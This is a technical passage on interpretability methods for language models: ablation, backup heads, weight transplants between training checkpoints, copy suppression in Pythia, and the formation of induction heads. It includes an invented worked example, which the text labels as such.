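Removing a component is the usual test of whether a model needs it, but other components can make up for the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found this in GPT-2 small, where three name-mover heads help write the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing all three lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

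Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing each candidate head from the intact model, removing it again after the main heads are gone, and checking which candidates' effects grow most. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they removed other trios of heads instead of the main ones, chosen to do similar damage, the figure was 40 percent.

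The name "backup" may be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components don't switch on when another one fails. They work against the main component all the time, and removing it releases that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues describe a component's contribution as

contribution = own part + γ × λ

where λ is the strength of the main component's signal (1 normally, 0 when it is neutral, −1 when reversed) and γ is a fixed number. A negative γ makes the component a counterweight. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 candidates had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights. A straight line is good evidence against a switch, at least between λ = −1 and 1, where they tested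 it.

Because of this, removing a head and transplanting it can change the score by different amounts. Suppose a late head adds 4 to the score and a counterweight with γ = −2 takes 2 away. Removing the head's signal then lowers the score by only 2, but transplanting the head into an early model that hasn't yet developed the counterweight raises it by 4.

Compensation also changes with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that compensation for one name-mover head grew steadily over much of fine-tuning. Removing a component can therefore have less and less effect even if the component doesn't change. Rivière and Trott removed the heads in Pythia-14M that attend to the clarifying word next to an ambiguous one. Removing these heads mattered earlier in training, but by the end it had no more effect than removing other heads.

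The removal method also has to stay the same across checkpoints. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt leaves different amounts of the signal in place.

### From a series of transplants to a date

To date a component, a researcher can repeat one transplant with many donors:

1. Choose the component, the matched control and the threshold using one set of prompts or one training run.
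2. Pick an early checkpoint that lacks the behavior as the recipient, and keep it for the whole series.
3. Transplant the component into it from each later checkpoint in turn, and do the same with the matched control.
4. Divide every change in the score by the gap between the recipient and the final model. A donor's own gap can be close to zero early on, which would inflate the result.
5. Find the earliest donor whose result exceeds the control's by more than the threshold, and confirm it on new prompts.

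In a series of parameter transplants, the recipient stays the same, so any difference in results between two donors comes from the transplanted component's weights. The reverse series, which puts the final model's component into each checkpoint, shows when the rest of the model became able to use that component.

The transplant date is only one of four that people might mean when they say that a circuit "formed":

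- The information is decodable when a probe trained on that checkpoint can recover it from new prompts.
- The component is active when it does its characteristic work, such as attending to the right token.
- Removal hurts when taking the component out of that checkpoint lowers the score by more than removing a matched one does.
- A transplant suffices when the component from that checkpoint closes a chosen share of the gap in an earlier one.

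In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Nesting depth became decodable within about 5,000 training steps, but deleting the directions that encoded it from trained models had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered long-distance accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection. The models may still use the depth information, since other tests suggested that it helps determine where they attend.

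An activation can also be necessary without carrying a reusable computation. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found heads in Qwen2.5 that the model needed to add and subtract clock times. Moving the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. An activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the recipient's raised it by 1.338, so the activation carried something broader than "add". This experiment moved activations between prompts in one model, but transplants between checkpoints need the same kind of control.

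### An invented example with four different dates

Head H helps the model name the city where a landmark stands. The transplants go into the step 512 checkpoint, which has a logit difference of −1, compared with 3 for the final model. The probe predicts which of two countries the landmark is in from the residual stream that H receives, so chance accuracy is 50 percent. The effect of a matched control has been subtracted from all removal and transplant values.

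| Step | Model's own score | Probe accuracy | H's attention to the landmark | Score lost by removing H | Gap closed by H at step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 54% | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | −0.9 | 83% | 0.04 | 0.0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | −0.7 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 94% | 0.66 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.2 | 35% |
| Threshold | | 75% | 0.30 | 0.4 | 25% |
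| Date | | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

At step 2,000 the information is available, but H hardly attends to the landmark and removing it does not lower the model's score, so there is no sign that H uses it. At step 3,000 H attends to the landmark, but the score barely depends on it.

The model relies on H at step 4,000, but transplanting H's weights from that step into the step-512 recipient has little effect. H may need an input that the recipient doesn't provide, or the recipient may be unable to use H's output. Grafting in H's output from step 4,000 would help distinguish the two, because the grafted output doesn't depend on the recipient's inputs to H. H from step 5,000 does work in the same recipient, so H's weights must have changed in a relevant way between steps 4,000 and 5,000.

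Removing H does less damage at step 5,000 than at step 4,000. A backup for H is a more likely explanation than H losing its role, because transplanting H works better than before. Removing H together with candidate backups would test this. A researcher who had sampled only steps 3,000 and 5,000 might have concluded that the model never needed H.

The table supports the claim that H's weights became sufficient, between steps 4,000 and 5,000, to close a quarter of the gap in the step-512 recipient. With a later recipient, that date could be earlier. The table doesn't support the broader claim that the circuit formed at step 4,000, or at any other single step.

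### How uncertain the date is

The spacing of the checkpoints limits the precision of every date. The information became decodable between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and H became active between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so the delay could be anything from a few steps to almost 2,000. If both changes had fallen between the same two checkpoints, even their order would be unknown. Dating them more precisely requires more checkpoints, not more prompts. Dahiya and Blondin trained an extra 160M model for this purpose, with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the transition.

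Measurement noise adds to the uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate this noise with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Prompts from one template tend to give similar results, so treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Dahiya and Blondin resampled the templates first and then the items within each. For one effect of 0.115 in their extra model, resampling only items gave a 95 percent interval of 0.047 to 0.184. Resampling templates too gave −0.072 to 0.292, which includes zero. Even the wider intervals are rough because they had only three or four templates per model. With three templates, one resample in nine contains a single template repeated three times.

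Training runs also need resampling. The researcher can resample seeds, then templates, then prompts, and recompute the date each time, using the same resampled prompts at every checkpoint. Averaging the curves across seeds first is a mistake because it can hide abrupt changes. If three runs jump at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, their average rises gradually even though each run changed abruptly.

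The choice of threshold can bias the date. In the table, a 10 percent threshold would move the transplant date from step 5,000 to step 4,000, which matches the removal date. A researcher who expects the two dates to coincide could easily justify 10 percent after seeing the curve. Setting the threshold on one seed and applying it to the others prevents this, and reporting the date at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the threshold. Statistical significance is a poor threshold because the first significant checkpoint tends to move earlier as the number of prompts grows.

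Looking for the first crossing also favors dates that are too early. If each of 20 checkpoints before the true onset has an independent 5 percent chance of crossing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Fresh prompts help as well. Dahiya and Blondin used one set of names to find the checkpoint where their model did worst, then repeated the search with another set and found the same checkpoint.

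## Worked example: moving one attention head back in time in Pythia

The October 2026 study by Dahiya and Blondin is a good model for a transplant experiment because they worked out what was wrong with the early model before moving anything into it. Their task, indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used it to study GPT-2 small. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears once, not "John", which appears twice. The score is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name has the higher logit, so chance is 50 percent.

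### The below-chance window

Pythia models start near chance on this task, get worse, and only then learn it. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in the 160M model (31.7 percent) and the 410M model (29.3 percent), and at step 1,000 in the 1B model (36.3 percent). Dahiya and Blondin call each model's lowest-accuracy checkpoint the floor, and the period around it the below-chance window. Accuracy later rose to nearly 100 percent.

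The problem is not visible in the 160M model's overall loss, which fell on a fixed sample of text from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. Tigges and colleagues, who studied the same task in the same models, wrote that performance generally does not decrease once learning begins, and considered circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance "generally not meaningful". But a model that had learned nothing about the task would score about 50 percent, so a score well below that needs an explanation.

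At the floor, the 160M model fails by giving the repeated name a higher probability (2.4 percent) than the correct name (1.2 percent), but on 98.7 percent of prompts its most likely next token is neither name.

Before looking inside the model, the researchers checked that the window wasn't specific to one run or one set of sentences. In nine other 160M runs from PolyPythias, each run's lowest accuracy was between 14.7 and 36.3 percent. With new names and new sentence templates, the official 160M model scored 34.2 percent at its lowest point. On 34 handwritten sentences with varied syntax, it scored 2.9 percent, or one correct answer.

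### The second mention changes its effect

To find where in the prompt the problem arises, Dahiya and Blondin next replaced the residual stream at one position, in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, with random vectors of the same length. The table gives the change in the logit difference, using the names from the example.

| Position replaced | At the floor | In the final model |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
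| "John", first mention | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The token after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |
| "John", second mention | +0.920 | −4.126 |

The effect changes sign only at the second mention. Destroying the information there improves the early model's answer but ruins the final model's correct one.

The other rows make it unlikely that this pattern comes from damage that merely evens out a model's logits. Such damage should have helped the early model at every position, but the intervention made the early model worse at two positions and improved even the final model at the first "John".

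This intervention replaces everything at a position, so it can't show which component uses the information or how. Finding that out requires intervening on individual heads.

### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find the heads behind the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of the 160M model's 144 heads in turn. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the correct name's probability and a stricter score, the three-name margin:

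three-name margin = logit of the correct name − the higher of the logits of the repeated name and an unrelated third name

The margin guards against a replacement that makes the repeated name less likely only by making another wrong name more likely. Twenty-one heads passed. The researchers ranked them on separate prompts and then fixed the set so that later results could not influence the choice.

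For the real test, they replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats. These prompts shared no names or templates with the test prompts. They didn't use an output from a single other prompt because it would carry that prompt's name, which could compete with "John" and improve the score without removing anything harmful.

The replacement improved the logit difference by 0.804 at 160M, 0.285 at 410M and 0.381 at 1B. The three-name margin also rose in all three models, though at 1B the interval that allows for shared templates included zero.

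The results so far show only that the heads do harm. To test whether they copy a name, the researchers replaced just the value vectors that these heads read at the first mention with those from a prompt that had a different name there. The second mention stayed the same. In the 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.257. The heads evidently copy whichever name they read, which justifies calling them copying heads.

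The same set did much less harm when tested later in training, and in the official 160M model it eventually became helpful.

### Information about repetition does not cause the error

Another possible explanation is that the early model detects the repetition and wrongly raises the name's logit in response. If so, having "John" in both places should raise its logit by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Dahiya and Blondin measured the difference and found it negative in every model, at −1.052 in the official 160M, so the match itself does not raise the logit further.

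They also looked for a single direction in the residual stream that distinguishes a repeated name from a new one at the second mention. A linear classifier found one easily. If that direction caused the error, subtracting it should have helped, but it made the 160M model steadily worse:

| Multiples of the direction removed | Accuracy | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 29.7% | −0.807 |
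| 1 | 29.0% | −0.859 |
| 2 | 27.0% | −0.954 |
| 4 | 23.0% | −1.072 |

Random directions, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels, changed almost nothing. The early model may already use the repetition slightly to favor the correct name, but the experiment doesn't test this. The researchers fitted and tested the direction on the same prompts, which would normally exaggerate an effect but can't easily explain one opposite to what was expected.

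*Detection Without Suppression* shows that the classifier's success means little here. During the window, a probe detected the repetition in Pythia-160M with 99 percent accuracy, but accuracy was already about 89 percent in the untrained network.

### Tracing the suppressing head backward

The final model must contain something that overcomes the copying. To find it, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the final model with its average and chose the head whose replacement lowered the score most. In the 160M model this was head 9 of layer 8. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), drawing on a 2024 analysis, lists the same head among those that help by making the wrong name less likely.

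This behavior resembles copy suppression, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified in language models. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model is already about to predict and lowers that word's logit. In GPT-2 small, such heads hurt performance on the naming task because they lower the correct name's logit. Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia, because the model already strongly predicts both names before the head acts, and the head lowers the logit of the name that occurs more often.

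The researchers then followed the same head, head 9 of layer 8, back through the checkpoints. They recorded how much it attends from the last token to the second "John", and how strongly its output points toward that name's row of the unembedding. A negative value in the last column means the head lowers the name's logit.

| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct output toward the repeated name |
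|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head learned where to attend between two consecutive public checkpoints, and its output kept strengthening long afterward. This also helps explain why the second mention's effect changes. At step 2,000, that position only contributed to the wrong answer, but the suppressing head later relies on it.

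Heads in this model are known to trade roles, so another head could have suppressed the name for a while and then stopped, and tracing one numbered head would not show it. Whatever else was active at the floor, though, wasn't strong enough to prevent the wrong preference.

### The transplant

So far the evidence is only a correlation, with one head becoming active just as accuracy recovers. To test whether what the head learned is enough to change the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's four weight matrices from the final checkpoint into the same head at step 2,000, when accuracy was lowest. They also copied the head's query, key and value biases, but not the attention layer's output bias, which all heads share. They left every other weight unchanged.

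The 160M model's logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. The final model scores 3.790, so

gap closed = (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 1.602 / 4.543 = 35.3 percent

The other two models gave similar or larger results:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (layer, number) | 8, 9 | 12, 12 | 11, 0 |
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| With the final head | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
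| Final model | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
| Gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy before and after | 31.7% → 68.7% | 29.3% → 89.3% | 36.3% → 81.0% |
| Gap closed by eight other heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| Loss from replacing the head in the final model | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

Transplanting one head out of 144 is enough to turn the early model's average preference for the wrong name into one for the right name. The transplanted head computes its output from the step-2,000 residual stream, so that stream must already contain enough information for the head to find the repeated name. The early model lacked a head that uses this information.

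The transplant's success was not guaranteed, because in the final model the head depends on earlier computation. In the 160M model, replacing the output of the first feed-forward block with its value on a prompt without repetition cut the head's attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68. None of this effect passed directly from the block to the head, so other components must pass the information on. Enough of this chain evidently worked by the floor for the transplant to succeed.

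At 410M, putting the head into the early model raised the score by 2.58, but replacing it in the final model lowered the score by only 1.76. Backup heads or counterweights in the final model could explain the difference, and so could a stronger wrong preference at the floor, which would give the head more to correct. The removal figures are likely to be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each head for having the largest removal effect.

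### Controls for the transplant

As a first control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight randomly chosen heads together, which closed between −4.7 and 10.7 percent of the gap. This control had an advantage over the suppressing head because it moved eight times as many weights, but it also had a disadvantage because the draw excluded the 20 heads that contribute most directly to the correct name. It also used only one random draw in each model. The result rules out a general benefit from mature weights as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the suppressing head is the only one that could help.

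The second control uses an activation graft. The researchers recorded the final head's output on each prompt and inserted it at the floor, then did the same with an unrelated head whose output has nearly the same norm.

| Change in the logit difference | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head's output | +0.583 | +0.752 |
| Unrelated head's output of similar norm | +0.013 | −0.351 |

The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from a large vector outweighing the wrong preference. Testing only one such head per model leaves some room for chance, but the differences are large.

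### What amplifying the early head shows about scale

The early head might already do the right thing too weakly, in which case the transplant would only have turned up the volume. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by multiplying the output of the 160M model's own head at step 2,000:

| Factor | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.753 |
| 2 | −0.744 |
| 4 | −0.720 |
| 8 | −0.655 |
| 16 | −0.535 |

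Even with the early head scaled to 16 times its normal size, accuracy reached only 36.3 percent. In the 410M model, the same factor gave a logit difference of −0.590 and an accuracy of 32.7 percent. The researchers conclude that the early head isn't a smaller version of the final one.

The conclusion is probably right, but the test alone doesn't prove it. The final head's direct output toward the repeated name is about 180 times as large as the early head's, so a factor of 16 makes up only a small part of the difference. The scores also rise steadily with the factor, and would reach zero at a factor of about 50 if the trend stayed linear. The experiment does rule out a moderate scale mismatch between the checkpoints as the reason the early head fails.

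The attention pattern is better evidence that the head had to learn to attend somewhere else. At the floor, the head gives the second mention less than 1 percent of its attention, while an even share across the example prompt's roughly 14 tokens would be about 7 percent. Multiplying the head's output amplifies what it gathers from all the other tokens but can't redirect its attention to the right one. Enlarging its queries and keys wouldn't help either, because scaling up the scores in a softmax reduces the weight on any position that already has less than an even share.

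A further experiment could separate the change in the head's attention from the change in its effect on the logits. Transplanting only the final query and key matrices would give the early head its later attention, while transplanting only the final value and output matrices would give it its later effect on the logits. Within one training run, each pair should be compatible enough with the early weights for the results to be interpretable.

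### Why the graft moves the model less than the weights

Transplanting the head's weights raised the score by 1.602 in the 160M model and 2.578 in the 410M model, while transplanting its recorded output raised it by only 0.583 and 0.752. The smaller gain from the output is surprising at first, because a mature head computed that output from mature inputs. Dahiya and Blondin don't explain the difference and treat the two results as answers to different questions, so the explanation that follows is inference.

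The transplanted head may respond to the early model's particular mistakes. A copy-suppression head makes the model less likely to predict names it is already about to predict. In the early model, the repeated name is ahead of the correct one, so the transplanted head can suppress it. The grafted output comes from a model in which other components may already have put the correct name ahead, so it may correct a different error from the one the early model makes.

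The number of token positions could also matter. The new weights operate at every token of the prompt, while the graft may have affected only the last one. The study describes the graft's location only as "the corresponding site". A graft at the last token would miss anything useful the head does at earlier tokens.

The outputs may also differ in size, because the transplanted head reads its input through the early model's normalization gains, which could make its output larger than the recorded one. The early unembedding may well weaken the final head's effect, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the two methods give different results, since the head's output passes through it in both.

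One more experiment would separate most of these explanations. The researcher would run the hybrid with the transplanted weights, record the head's output at the last token, and insert that output into the unmodified early model. If the score rose by about 1.6, the weight transplant's advantage would come from a better or larger output at that token, and comparing the two outputs' norms would show how much of it was due to size. If the score rose by much less, the rest would have to come from the head's outputs at earlier tokens.

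### Adding the heads that write the correct name

The mature behavior needs heads that raise the correct name as well as heads that suppress the wrong one. In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin kept the transplanted suppressing head and then added, one at a time, the final weights of the heads that most strongly raise the correct name. Adding eight of these heads raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 percent and accuracy from 89.3 to 93.3 percent.

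This result fits a division of labor between suppressing and writing heads. But the eight unrelated heads had closed 10.7 percent of the gap at this size without any suppressing head, so part of the extra 20 points could be a general benefit of mature weights. A matching control would have added eight unrelated heads on top of the suppressing head. The researchers did the reconstruction only at 410M.

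### When copying and suppression begin

The researchers dated both processes in their extra 160M run, which has its floor at step 2,850. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released the run's checkpoints as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. The checkpoints are 200 steps apart from step 3,000 to the end of the run at step 10,000.

To compare copying and suppression on one scale, they fixed a set of 12 copying heads from the floor and a set of 15 suppressing heads from the end of this run. They applied the same replacement to both sets at a series of checkpoints. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, and the suppressing heads were reliably helpful from step 6,000.

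The order of events is better supported than the dates. Step 1,800 was the earliest checkpoint in the comparison, so copying may have begun well before it. "Reliably" means that the confidence interval excluded zero, so both dates could move earlier with more prompts. The suppressing heads may also have begun to help before step 6,000, since recovery in the official 160M model was under way by step 3,000.

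The study doesn't show when the head's weights first became sufficient for the behavior, because the final checkpoint was the only donor. Transplanting the head from each checkpoint of the denser run into the one at step 2,850 would show this, and the necessary files are public.

### Other models and tasks

The effect also changes sign in larger Pythia models and in two other model families. Each effect is the change in the logit difference. The GPT-2 rows come from two independent training runs.

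| Model and early step | What the researchers replaced | Early effect | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, 2,000 | Residual stream at the second mention | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia 12B, 2,000 | Residual stream at the second mention | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| GPT-2, run A, 1,500 | Output of the first feed-forward block | +1.123 | −4.081 |
| GPT-2, run B, 1,500 | Output of the first feed-forward block | +1.472 | −4.607 |
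| OLMo 1B, 1,000 | Residual stream at the second mention | +0.045 | −5.137 |

In the two GPT-2 runs, the head that would later do the suppressing had almost no effect at step 1,500, but replacing it in the final models lowered the score by 1.928 and 1.506. It was head 10 of layer 10 in one run and head 7 of layer 10 in the other, so development followed the same order in both runs but involved different heads. The OLMo result is much weaker. Early accuracy was 43.7 percent, not far below chance, and the replacement removed only about a fifth of the wrong preference.

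Dahiya and Blondin didn't repeat the transplant in any of these models. They acknowledge that their full account of copying followed by suppression covers three Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they caution that the wider results don't show that the other models use the same circuit.

Other tasks gave mixed results. In a test of factual recall with a competing answer, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7 percent by the end of training. A head that suppresses the competing answer in the final model had almost no effect when accuracy was low. For subject-verb agreement, replacing the residual stream at a distracting noun had the same small positive effect early and late in training.

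### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not establish why training produced copying before suppression, but they trained small models from scratch to see what kind of data can produce a dip.

In the simplest case, a two-layer transformer was trained on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 percent of them, the right answer was to copy the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten training runs fell below chance on the rarer rule for a period, and in nine of them the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol changed sign, as it had in Pythia.

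They also mixed naming sentences into ordinary text. When these made up 5 or 15 percent of the sequences, accuracy on new names fell below chance and then recovered in all three runs at each rate. At 30 percent, the models were already above chance at the first evaluation after training began. With no naming sentences, they never learned the task.

A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, and the mixture of data affects whether one appears. This makes the training data a plausible cause in Pythia too. But "copying" in the symbol task only describes which answer is correct, and the researchers didn't check whether those models contain copying heads like Pythia's. Two other models, trained only on ordinary web text, developed the harmful sensitivity to repetition but never a strong preference for the correct name, so we can't use them to learn what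 eventually makes suppression form.

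## Induction heads: supplying parts of a circuit while training continues

To see how having part of a circuit earlier would change what a model learns next, researchers supply that part and let training continue. A transplant into a frozen checkpoint can't show this. Much of the work on continued training uses induction heads, because their circuit is small and forms abruptly.

### The circuit on a five-token sequence

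Take the sequence "a b c a b", which should continue with "c". In an early layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from every token and records in the residual stream which token it finds there:

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | – |
| 2 | b | "preceded by a" |
| 3 | c | "preceded by b" |
| 4 | a | "preceded by c" |
| 5 | b | "preceded by a" |

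The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, b. Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches only position 3. The head attends there, its value matrix reads the token c, and its output matrix raises c's logit.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that this circuit forms during a sudden change early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in that window and then stayed level. The training loss had a bump, the only place where its curve steepened. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, showed neither change.

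As expected from the circuit, models became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at predicting text that broke its earlier pattern, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

The usual explanation for why induction heads form suddenly is that neither head in the circuit reduces the loss without the other, so training does little to strengthen either one until both have partly formed. Testing this requires supplying one head and watching how the other develops.

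### Clamping parts of the circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) introduced a method called clamping, which fixes chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training while the rest of the model learns as usual.

The task uses images of handwritten characters. A sequence contains two characters, each followed by a label, and then a query character that matches one of the two. After "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model can't memorize them and has to use the ones in the sequence.

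The model has two layers with eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. It first learns to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 percent accuracy, and stays there for a while. Then the loss drops suddenly and accuracy reaches 99.99 percent.

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five steps:

1. A layer-1 head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
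3. A layer-2 head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label it finds to the output.

They then supplied different steps in a model with only one working head in layer 2. For example, they supplied the whole match by setting that head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. They supplied the copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels as the model's logits.

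| Supplied throughout training | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token (step 1) | Much the same |
| All of layer 1's part (steps 1 and 2) | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
| The whole match (steps 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key in 3) | A smooth decline with no sudden drop |
| Copying (step 5 and the value in 3) | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
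| Layer 1's part and copying | Close to a smooth decline |

From these curves they identified three subcircuits: one attends and copies in layer 1, one matches queries to keys in layer 2, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier work had often proposed the first two, but most researchers had assumed that the third was easy to learn.

A small calculation shows why three parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a sudden drop together. Singh and colleagues used vectors, but single numbers are enough. Suppose the model must learn *a*, *b* and *c* so that their product is 1, with

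loss = ½ (1 − *abc*)²

Gradient descent then changes *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*) × *b* × *c*. If all three start at 0.1, each initially changes at a rate of about 0.01, so the loss barely falls at first. As they grow, each speeds up the others and the loss suddenly falls. Fixing *c* at 1 raises the initial rate for *a* to about 0.1, which shortens the plateau. Fixing both *b* and *c* at 1 raises it to 0.9, and the error then shrinks exponentially with no plateau.

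The three subcircuits also explain results that weren't used to identify them. Increasing the number of character classes or labels delays the sudden drop. With the other two subcircuits clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because fixing weights had given misleading results. They had tried training layer 2 on top of a fully trained, frozen layer 1. Layer 2 learned much faster when layer 1 came from a run with the same seed than when it came from either of two other seeds, though all three versions of layer 1 contained working previous-token heads. The speeds differed because each run writes the previous token along its own directions, so layers from different seeds don't match. Setting the attention pattern by hand avoids this problem, but the researcher has to know the ideal pattern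 beforehand.

### Heads that removal misses

Several of the finished model's eight layer-2 heads act as induction heads. Removing the strongest one left accuracy at about 98 percent, and removing any other made almost no difference. Since other heads can make up for a removed one, Singh and colleagues also tested heads individually by switching off all the other layer-2 heads. The strongest head alone also reached about 98 percent, and several others did well on their own.

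They then trained the model from the start with only one layer-2 head. Each of the eight heads could learn the task on its own, but the sudden drop came later than in the full model. So the extra heads speed up learning even though the finished model hardly needs them, which no test on the finished model could have shown.

### Grafting a circuit into a random model

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (November 2026) used the actual weights of a trained circuit instead of ideal activations. They studied pre-pretraining, a short first phase of training, often on artificial data, that can make the main training more efficient. They trained a donor model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, embedding and unembedding so that any remaining advantage had to come from the layers between.

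After 30 million words of main training, this model had a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. To find which parts were responsible for the advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied groups of components from the donor into a random model before the main training. They also replaced the same groups in the donor with new random weights. The table gives the share of the donor's gain that each model reached after 30 million words.

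| Components | Grafted into a random model | Randomized in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and 6 circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| 6 circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| 6 random heads | −12% | 97% |
| 2 previous-token heads | 31% | 87% |
| 4 induction heads | 19% | 71% |

Layer 0 (the model's first layer) and the six circuit heads (two previous-token heads and four induction heads) together recover 79 percent of the gain. Layer 0 alone recovers only 14 percent, and the six heads alone recover 15 percent. The interaction between them accounts for the remaining 79 − 14 − 15 = 50 points, half of the whole gain.

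The heads do so poorly alone because they depend on two things from layer 0. Some layer 0 attention heads copy the current token in a form that the later heads can use, and the layer 0 feed-forward block writes nearly the same vector at every position. A previous-token head has to attend by position regardless of the tokens, and it can do this if its queries and keys barely vary between positions. With rotary encoding, the attention score then depends only on the distance between the positions.

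The main previous-token head still worked perfectly when Fittschen and colleagues replaced the output of the donor's feed-forward block with its average, but the head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when they set that output to zero.

The 15 percent figure is the most useful one in the table for planning a parameter transplant. The recipient had 30 million words to learn suitable inputs for the grafted heads, but the heads still helped little. In a frozen recipient, the same heads would presumably have done nothing, and a researcher could easily have concluded that they didn't matter. Grafting the previous-token heads alone worked better than grafting all six. It is safer to transplant a component together with whatever supplies its inputs, then remove parts.

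The grafted layer 0 could have carried some knowledge of language, since it makes up most of the 9.7 million transplanted parameters. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand. They measured statistics of the donor's circuit, such as how strongly each head responds to position, and wrote new weights with the same properties into a randomly initialized model. After training on 30 million words, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5 and 102 percent of the donor's gain. The circuit's function can therefore explain the advantage at that point.

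The reverse test is harder to interpret when training continues. Removing both previous-token heads from the frozen donor reduced the attention score of one important induction head from 0.70 to 0.01. Yet a donor that started the main training with these two heads randomized kept 87 percent of its advantage, probably because training soon rebuilt them or used other heads instead. Randomizing a part before training measures how hard it is to replace, which can differ greatly from how much the finished model relies on it.

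The study also shows that an existing circuit determines where induction heads form. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random layers three times, with different embeddings, data order and tokenizers, and the three models had no induction head in common. When they did the same with the English donor's layers, the models had induction heads at only four positions in total, three of which appeared in all three models. With layers from a donor trained on sequences of brackets, which had formed no induction heads, the models had them at 19 different positions, with none in common.

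The advantage was temporary. After 10 million words, the best English donor's perplexity was 45 percent lower than the random model's, but after 300 million words the difference was about 1 percent, within the noise. By then the random model had formed its own induction heads, and the bracket donor had overtaken the English one. The grafts were evaluated only at 30 million words, so the 79 percent is a share of a gain that later disappears.

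### Parts from other moments in training

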